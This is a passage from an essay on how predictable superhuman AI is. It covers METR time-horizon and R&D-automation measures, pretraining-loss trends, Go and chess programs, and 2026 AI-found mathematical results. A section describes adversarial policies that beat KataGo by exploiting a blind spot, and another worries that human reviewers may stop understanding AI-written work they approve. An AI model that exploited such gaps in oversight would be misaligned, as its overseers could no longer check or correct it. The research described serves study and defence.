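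Even a tenfold speed-up would not show that an explosion was coming, because in Jones's equation more researchers always speed up progress at first, whether r is above or below 1. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. His main doubt is that a shortage of computing power for experiments could become serious later, when far more AI researchers want to use the same machines. So far, labor has helped to double the pace without a matching increase in computing power, which counts against economists who expected a shortage to prevent even this.

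### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, covers models that the public can use. To calculate it, METR records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks. A model's time horizon is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If a model has a horizon of 27 hours, a task of that length takes a skilled person 27 hours, but the model may finish it in one hour or fail in five minutes.

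*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, mostly in software, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a model released a year later could complete tasks that take a person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, with a 50% success rate.

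This trend is one of the best reasons to think some results of AI progress are predictable. A forecaster can extend the curve by a few months without a theory of how the next model will think. For this reason, Toner and colleagues consider the trend unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts.

However, the forecast is for tasks that a model completes half the time, which is too unreliable for many jobs. If a project consists of ten tasks and a model has an even chance at each, it will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts unless somebody catches its mistakes. The horizon is shorter when measured at a higher success rate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues noted in March 2026, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, that the best model they knew of succeeded 80% of the time on coding tasks that took experts an hour and ten minutes. The forecast also covers only whether a model will complete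 a task, so how the model will do it remains as unpredictable as before.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of record. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The model's average error at the end of this stage, called pretraining, is its pretraining loss. If the model gave the correct next word a probability of p, its loss on that word is −ln p. A probability of ¼ gives a loss of 1.39 and ⅓ gives 1.10, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity expresses the same measure as the number of equally likely words the model would be choosing among, which falls from 4 to 3 in this example.

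In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's loss is key to understanding the course of AI progress, because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict. He published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 from 2022. OpenAI measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes, would suggest a slowdown instead. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about the same percentage,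 so a steady rate of growth in computing power produces slightly smaller falls each year.

If effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computers, had been tripling every year, it would have to grow by at least 3⁷, or about 2,200 times, a year to make the loss fall seven times as fast under the same law. No company can buy chips that quickly, so either OpenAI's methods improved enormously or the old law doesn't describe what happened well.

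gw (2026) suggests a less dramatic reason in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Progress that would normally have taken two years may therefore have arrived in a few months, without much help from AI. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, only that any other explanation should have to be more convincing. If it's right, the line should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The sample may also exaggerate the break, because a model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better without improving as much at anything else.

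The loss is also an unreliable guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap equals nine months of progress at the pace dprkay read from METR's graph of Anthropic's recent models, about 29 points a year.

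In 2026, conversely, the loss broke sharply from its trend, while the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar METR index did not. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which may explain the mismatch. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis. Whether AI progress stayed on a predictable curve in 2026 therefore depends on the measure, which is a practical example of Ord's warning about the choice of scale.

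### Tasks with no answer key

Time horizons and index scores come mostly from tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best in these subjects because developers can reward a correct answer automatically. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, since it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

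Two experiments by METR suggest that progress has been slower on such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. In the other experiment, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

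"How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (Epoch AI, November 2026) supports the same conclusion. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, though they had roughly tied on Epoch's index.

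An average of 82% could mean that a model is almost ready to do the job, or that it does the routine parts well and fails at the part for which Epoch hires researchers. For research tasks, the trouble with key findings suggests the latter, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Epoch is also just one employer, with high standards, and a model can be very useful to a researcher who corrects its mistakes.

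Another advantage of such tests is that a model can't have memorized unpublished answers. In the "shadow evaluations" of 2026, researchers likewise graded AI attempts at their own unpublished research questions, which they knew better than anyone else. These evaluations test research ability better than public benchmarks, whose answers may be in a model's training data. But a researcher may mark down a good approach because it differs from their own, and few researchers can grade enough attempts to draw a smooth curve.

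AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics, so these findings don't show that AI is incapable of original work. But proofs are unusual because people can check them without running experiments. A new training method may look excellent in a small experiment and fail in a large one that costs millions of dollars.

### Why the same figures support opposite forecasts

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, organized the 2025 workshop for people who disagreed about these questions, including researchers at leading AI companies, policy experts and forecasters. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past one another because they had different ideas of how automation works.

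| Model | What happens as AI automates research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over one task after another, progress speeds up each time, and bottlenecks soon disappear. |
| Fizzle | AI may take over most of the work, but its improvements become too small to sustain the process. |
| Amdahl's law | AI never masters some tasks, and these limit the speed of everything else. |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of useful work that AI can't yet do. |

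Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. If AI doubles the speed of every task, f is 1 and s is 2, so progress is twice as fast. If AI does half of the work almost instantly and can't help with the rest, f is ½ and s is enormous, so progress is again twice as fast. METR's main estimate fits both companies equally well. But further improvements to AI could make the first company ten times as fast, whereas the second will stay at two until AI learns a task that it can't do now.

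To find out which company is more like Anthropic, we would need to know how much AI helps with each part of the work, which METR's public report does not show. The weak results on research judgment suggest that at least some parts are lagging, but the absence of obvious bottlenecks suggests that those parts have not yet held back the rest.

More data may not end the disagreement, because each side can explain away evidence that seems to favor the other. At the time of the workshop, AI models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. If AI automates many tasks quickly, those who expect fast progress will expect the remaining tasks to follow, and those who expect slow progress will reply that the automated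 tasks were the easy ones. Both responses are reasonable, because a bottleneck that has not yet had any effect would not show up in the data.

Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from writing code, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting the direction of a research program. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that we may see little evidence of progress there until shortly before AI can do everything. METR tried to measure one of these higher skills by requesting new test designs, but a score of zero doesn't show how soon it will rise.

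### What better measurements could settle

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures that together would give a fuller picture. Companies could track how researchers divide their time, what share of the research budget goes to computers rather than staff, and which actions AI systems may take without a person's approval. They could also run experiments comparing people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together.

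Some of these would help distinguish the four models. If the pie is expanding, researchers' timesheets should keep showing new kinds of work. If Amdahl's law holds, people should spend a growing share of their time on the same few tasks that AI does little to speed up. In an explosion, there would soon be very little human work to record. But much of this information is commercially sensitive, and companies now decide what to publish. Even when a company cooperates, a lot can be left out, as Anthropic's redactions show.

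With complete data, we would know how fast AI was improving and how much of the research it was doing. We could then predict somewhat better when AI would reach a given score. We still could not infer from a score or a growth curve what a more capable system would invent or try to do.

One of the proposed measures bears on whether AI's work is becoming incomprehensible. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that automated research may produce results that are harder for people to understand, perhaps because they use new mathematics, and errors that are harder to notice. They want companies to recheck AI-written code and analyses, count the defects, and compare work people reviewed closely with work they barely checked. If close review caught most defects one year and hardly any the next, the reviewers would have good reason to suspect that they no longer understood what they were approving.

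## Experiments with game programs that surpass people

People's longest experience with superhuman programs is in board games. Programs have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016. Players of both games record their moves and have ratings for strength, so researchers can test separately whether people can predict a program's moves, predict the winner, and understand the moves afterwards.

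### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. According to *The move that taught a machine to dream*, a web page about the game, Go tradition held that stones there were too far from the edge to fight for territory and too close to it to build influence.

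Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that almost all the commentators said no human would play the move. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

AlphaGo had learned from human games which moves people tend to make, and it estimated the chance of a human playing this one at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. About 325 points on the board were empty, so by that estimate someone picking a point at random would have been about thirty times more likely than an expert to choose AlphaGo's move. The experts' knowledge of Go made them worse at predicting this move because it led them to overlook it.

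In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), writes that commentators first took the move for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. He calls this "incredible foresight". Some of that apparent foresight may be hindsight, since a stone near the middle of the board is likely to end up close to some important fight, whether or not AlphaGo foresaw which one. Either way, people can understand what the stone did for AlphaGo, even though the move was unpredictable.

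The stronger player can also fail to foresee the weaker one's moves. AlphaGo did not foresee Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, according to the Chinese newspaper article *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, 2026). AlphaGo then made elementary mistakes and resigned, though it won the match 4–1.

### How often players choose the same move as a program

The chess argument rules out perfect prediction of a stronger player but leaves open how good an imperfect prediction can be. Several studies help estimate this by comparing people's moves with those of stronger programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared professional Go players' moves with the choices of KataGo, a publicly available superhuman program. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev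 and colleagues, 2025) asked four chess grandmasters to find the moves chosen by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared ordinary chess players with Leela, an engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero.

| Human players | Program | Share of moves that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Go professionals, first 60 moves of each game, 1950–2021 | KataGo | about 40% |
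| Chess world champions, on difficult puzzles | AlphaZero | 25% |
| Chess players of various strengths | Strong versions of Leela | at most 46% |

A Go player who chose moves at random would match KataGo about once in 330 moves. The professionals matched it more than a hundred times as often, but they still chose a different move more than half the time. Most of the players were trying to win rather than guess what a program would do, so these figures don't quite measure prediction. A player who tried to guess might do better, and a mismatch means little when two moves are equally good.

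One strong version of the chess engine Leela chose the same move as the human player 40% of the time, whether that player was rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. That is much less agreement than we would expect if greater strength were enough to make weaker players predictable. Maia, a network trained on human games to predict human moves, did better. So predicting somebody's moves seems to depend heavily on having studied that kind of player, which weakens the idea that a superior mind could predict us while we could not predict it.

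Unpredictable moves are not a sign of strength. At reduced levels, the chess engine Stockfish sometimes chooses slightly worse moves at random. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) reports a test of 100,000 games in which the sequences from move 15 to move 20 were almost all different. Nobody could have predicted these sequences, even with a copy of the program, yet full-strength Stockfish would still beat the weakened version.

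Recent experiments with language models also suggest that prediction is partly a separate skill. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a forecaster that reads one answer from a reasoning model, and the model's written reasoning, then estimates how likely the model is to repeat the answer or which parts of the question led to it. After training on this task, the forecaster was more accurate than the much larger models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same material without such training. It used less than a ten-thousandth of their computing power. But it had already seen the answer, like someone who has watched AlphaGo play move 37 and must say whether AlphaGo would make the same move again.

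*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) includes a method closer to what we would need for a future superintelligence. The forecaster predicts how a model will behave after further training by looking at how strictly weaker models behaved after training on the same data. This can work only if the stronger model resembles the weaker ones in the relevant way, which is hard to confirm before the stronger model exists.

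### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

Schut and colleagues investigated whether AlphaZero used concepts that human chess players lacked, and whether players could learn them. They looked for possible concepts in the network's internal activity, as patterns that distinguished the sequences of moves AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero play new positions, and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

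The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
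| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to attack a knight. If Black drives the bishop away with a pawn, it retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This apparent waste of time helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the defenses around Black's king. White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. A world champion didn't find AlphaZero's move, but a reader who knows the rules can follow this explanation.

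The grandmasters called such ideas "clever" and "not natural". Schut and colleagues could not name the ideas without oversimplifying them, so they taught only by example, and the grandmasters learned to use ideas that nobody had described well. People often learn chess from examples, but this makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from understanding the ideas and how much came from a better feel for AlphaZero's style.

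The evidence is weak because the study had only four players. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying made no difference, and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would rise about 5% of the time. The study had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set may have been easier, or that the players may have learned only to look for strange moves.

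The experiment also doesn't measure what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the test on the weaker program removed 97.6% of the candidate patterns before any human saw them. Many of these were probably not useful ideas, but the test would also have removed any idea too difficult for the weaker program.

### What Go professionals learned from the machines

Shin and colleagues used far more data, 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. For every move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two moves. If KataGo estimated a 60% chance after its own move and 57% after the professional's, the professional's move lost three percentage points and scored 97 out of 100.

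The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017. The average loss per move shrank by about 0.6 percentage points. This is a large improvement, since each player makes 30 of the 60 moves that Shin and colleagues examined, and a gain of 0.6 points on each would add up to roughly 18 points.

Players also began trying new sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the move in each game that first produced a sequence nobody had played before. These new moves were on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves before the programs arrived, but only about 0.1 points worse afterwards, so players were experimenting more successfully.

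Professionals might simply have memorized the programs' moves, but several results count against this as the whole explanation:

- Scores also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice.
- They rose between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 the sequence was new in 99% of games.
- They rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommended play.

The moves KataGo rates highly win games, and no better standard for judging play is available. Its ratings could still be biased towards players who train with such programs, since they may learn to favor the same moves.

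A natural experiment supports the view that the programs caused the improvement. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The review also cites a study in which younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

Some of what the programs do remains hard for people to copy. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. When there are many such links, a single stone can affect fights all over the board. Since 2016, professionals have kept more of these links open for longer, almost as many as a strong program does. But the rise began around 2008, when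 weaker programs were already improving, so AlphaGo can't have started it. People also make more mistakes as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates stay low. Players may have learned which complicated positions are worth having without learning to handle them as well as a machine.

### Strong programs that lose to bad play

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. The program won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer.

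The attacker loses to amateurs at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often lowers this estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

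The attack on KataGo limits the claim that we can predict who will win even if we can't predict the moves. The Elo system gives each player a single number, which can't represent a cycle in which amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats the amateurs. Anyone who relied on ratings would have bet heavily on KataGo and lost. The usual prediction assumes an opponent who plays normally, not one who has searched for the program's weaknesses.

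KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. This stopped the original attacker, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of this repair and two others. They trained a new attacker against each repaired program and let the program search about 65,000 positions per move.

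| Repair | Games won by a fresh attacker |
|---|---|
| More training on positions from earlier attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately improving the attacker and KataGo | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

All three attackers again captured rings of stones, though the rings looked slightly different. People can easily defend against every version of the attack once they know about it. After the repairs, a program rarely lost to an attack it had trained against, and new attacks that worked against deep search were harder to find. In Pelrine's win over a repaired KataGo on the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo played without searching ahead.

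We can't infer that a superintelligence would have a similar weakness. The attackers could practice against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, and a more general mind might notice after one loss that something was wrong. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But the results show that a system can be far better than us at a task and still misunderstand something about it that we easily understand.

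### When the winner was hard to foresee

The strongest go programs now almost always win an even game against a person who plays normally. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has been rated above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 should win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

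The winner was much harder to predict in March 2016, because AlphaGo's strength was still uncertain. Hassabis writes that AlphaGo won a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible. People can be confident about who will win only once they know which player is stronger.

To predict who will win a handicap game, people also need to know how much stronger the program is. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone advantage. KataGo had overwhelmed other professionals under these conditions, and people in the Go world thought Shin would do well to win once, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He had prepared with AI programs for hours every day, but the third move of the first game took him completely by surprise, and he said it made all that preparation useless. He lost that game and won the next two.

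At the start of the last game, a computer estimated that Shin's two stones gave him a 99% chance of winning. The experts' prediction was quite different because they expected Shin to make mistakes, whereas such an estimate assumes that the rest of the game will be played at the program's level. Shin kept the position quiet, avoided large fights and won by 11½ points. This strategy didn't require him to foresee KataGo's moves in detail, because surprising moves could do him less harm in a quiet position.

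Three games are too few to establish what handicap would make the best human player equal to KataGo. But even after ten years of experience with superhuman Go programs, experts misjudged how much of an advantage a person would need, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of contests between people and superior machines.

### Known rules and a known goal

Dean points out that Go has fixed rules and a single reward at the end, for winning, so everyone knew the programs' goal. Even in Go, a small difference in goals changes what happens. AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning and played safely once it was ahead, according to 羊城晚报, whereas KataGo is also designed to win by as many points as possible. An observer who knew only that both programs were built to win could have predicted the winner but not the margin. The goal in Russell's example of the cancer cure left something far more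 serious unspecified.

Games can't test whether a superior mind would do something unimaginable, because a player can choose only among moves that the rules allow. Hassabis thinks that for true invention, an AI system would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy such as move 37.

Go players also had unusually good conditions for learning from a superior machine. They could use the program to analyze any position as often as they liked, and they found out within hours whether an idea had won the game. The program stayed the same while they studied it, and its moves affected nothing outside the game. If a superintelligence redesigned an economy, people might have to wait decades to see whether a strange decision was good, and the superintelligence might have made millions of other decisions by then.

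## What AI-found mathematics shows about human understanding

A Go program can only make moves that the rules allow, however strange they look. Mathematicians have more freedom because they can define new objects and borrow ideas from any field, so a superhuman mathematician could produce work that people can't follow at all. In 2026, AI systems settled several problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These results give us early evidence of how much AI-found mathematics people understand.

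### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of 1 has almost 2n such pairs, because most points have four neighbors at that distance. A grid with a spacing of 1/5 has almost 6n. Since 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², most points now have twelve others exactly one unit away. Finer grids do better, but the gain grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs in any arrangement would be less than n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

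*Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (Math Scholar, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 a model developed by OpenAI found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that no such ε exists, and nobody had refuted him in eighty years. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (May 2026). Verifying it required following its steps, so the ideas the model used were within the reach of specialists.

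The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches small volumes near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible nearby, so no two inputs close to that point give the same output. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are. Several mathematicians had published incorrect proofs of the conjecture, so they at least had expected it to be true.

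On July 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

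u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy),

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking the three points takes only school arithmetic. For the second point, the third coordinate of the result is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is 0. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that by the time he woke up, the example had already passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line.

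This check doesn't explain why the example works. The next day the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog. Written out as above, he observed, the example "appears like a massive miracle". The determinant of such a map could have more than a thousand coefficients that need to cancel, far more than there are coefficients in the map to adjust, so brute force would be very unlikely to find one that works. But mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, which Tao retold using as little advanced machinery as possible:

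1. Multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, and the result is a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can arise in three ways, because any of its three factors could have been the linear one. So the map from pairs of polynomials to their products isn't reversible everywhere.
2. It is reversible nearby, as long as the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common. If the linear factor was t − 1 and the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly. The root near 1 must still belong to the linear factor.
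3. The pairs have five coefficients and the cubics have four. Fixing the scale of the polynomials and allowing only certain cubics reduces both to three dimensions.
4. The conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, so the remaining pairs must form such a space in disguise. There are three essentially different ways to choose the allowed cubics, and one of them works. A change of coordinates then gives the formulas above.

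Only the last step still looks like luck. At a crucial point, two equations that might have had six solutions turn out to have exactly one, and Tao has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why the disguise works. The rest uses roots, factors and changes of coordinates, which are all very old ideas. The example was extremely hard to find, but within a day people could explain most of it without new concepts and without knowing how Fable had found it.

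### A proof that experts expected

A quantum computer can sometimes solve a problem after reading exponentially less of its input than an ordinary computer needs, usually because the input hides a pattern. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture implying that this can't happen for yes-or-no questions about most randomly chosen inputs.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains it with a dial connected to on-off switches. The dial shows a number between 0 and 1, and a polynomial in the switch settings determines the number. A switch's influence is the change in the reading when someone flips it, squared and averaged over all settings. If the reading is

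0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃,

flipping the fourth switch always changes it by 0.5, so that switch has an influence of 0.25. The third switch has an influence of only 0.01.

When there are many switches, each one may matter very little. If a dial shows 1 when most of a million and one switches are on, and 0 otherwise, flipping a given switch changes the reading in only about one in 1,250 settings of the switches. But the polynomial for this dial has an enormous degree, so it has to multiply a great many switches together. According to the conjecture, if a dial's polynomial has a low degree and its reading varies appreciably, at least one switch must have appreciable influence, however many switches there are.

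If a quantum computer reads its input only a few times, its probability of answering yes is a low-degree polynomial in the input bits. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate it by reading the most influential bit, then the next most influential, until the remaining bits hardly matter.

A research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. It had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture by the third day of a run, and later improved the result twice. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that most researchers had not believed in the speedups the result rules out. He thought people would very likely have found a proof themselves, given some more years.

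Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the proof and wrote an exposition, which was available two days after PSI's announcement. They saw the proof before the public did, so the date doesn't show exactly how long they took. PSI credits earlier ideas by several mathematicians, and the four researchers described the proof as bringing existing lines of work together "in a rather magical way". This sounds like Vinge's weak superhumanity, a mind that does what good human mathematicians do but much faster.

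When he wrote, Aaronson did not yet understand the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because Lean had accepted it and other experts had understood it. Mathematicians were often in this position before AI too, since few can check work far from their own specialty.

### Five pages on invariant subspaces

When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. If a transformation keeps every point of a line or other flat space within that space, mathematicians call the space an invariant subspace. In infinitely many dimensions, a transformation may have no invariant line. For example, suppose a rule moves every entry in an endless list of numbers one place to the right and puts a 0 at the front. It keeps no line in place, but it turns lists that start with 0 into lists that start with 0, so those lists form an invariant subspace.

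The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which are infinite-dimensional spaces with lengths and angles. It asks whether every reasonably well-behaved linear transformation of such a space maps some smaller subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper by an internal Claude model that gives a negative answer by constructing a counterexample. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) contrasts the paper's length with a century of research.

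Experts had no settled expectation about the answer. Mathematicians had known since the 1970s of counterexamples in Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but the angles between them need not be defined. But Per Enflo, who built the first such counterexample, posted an argument in 2023 that none exist in Hilbert spaces.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes the new transformation as a stack of small shifting blocks. Shifts like the one above are among the first examples that students learn. The arrangement is new, but none of its parts is obviously unfamiliar to mathematicians. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, so a few people understood it before its release. It isn't yet clear how easily other mathematicians can follow it, because a five-page argument can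 still be very dense.

The auditors rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three separate checking programs. They also confirmed that its statement was about Hilbert spaces. If it had mistakenly been about Banach spaces, the programs would still have accepted the proof, but mathematicians had already known that result for decades.

### Checking the Riemann proof

In the cases so far, people understood the result soon after it was found, or before it became public. For the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, checking came long before understanding.

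The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the standard estimate is about 3,100 too high. According to the hypothesis, the error for numbers up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 100,000 when x is ten billion. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a statement about where the zeta function equals zero. Most mathematicians expected it to be true.

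On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a proof he had found with Claude and a four-page note that doesn't contain it. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take 201 days.

People who use Lean certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, which Buzzard had proposed nine days before the certification:

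1. The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it there, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement. Two separate tools compared the theorem with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent programs checked every step, and two of them come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

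All this required people to understand the statement of the theorem and trust the checking programs, but nobody had to understand the argument. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted on November 22 that nobody yet understood it. Buzzard made the same point in a remark quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026): "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

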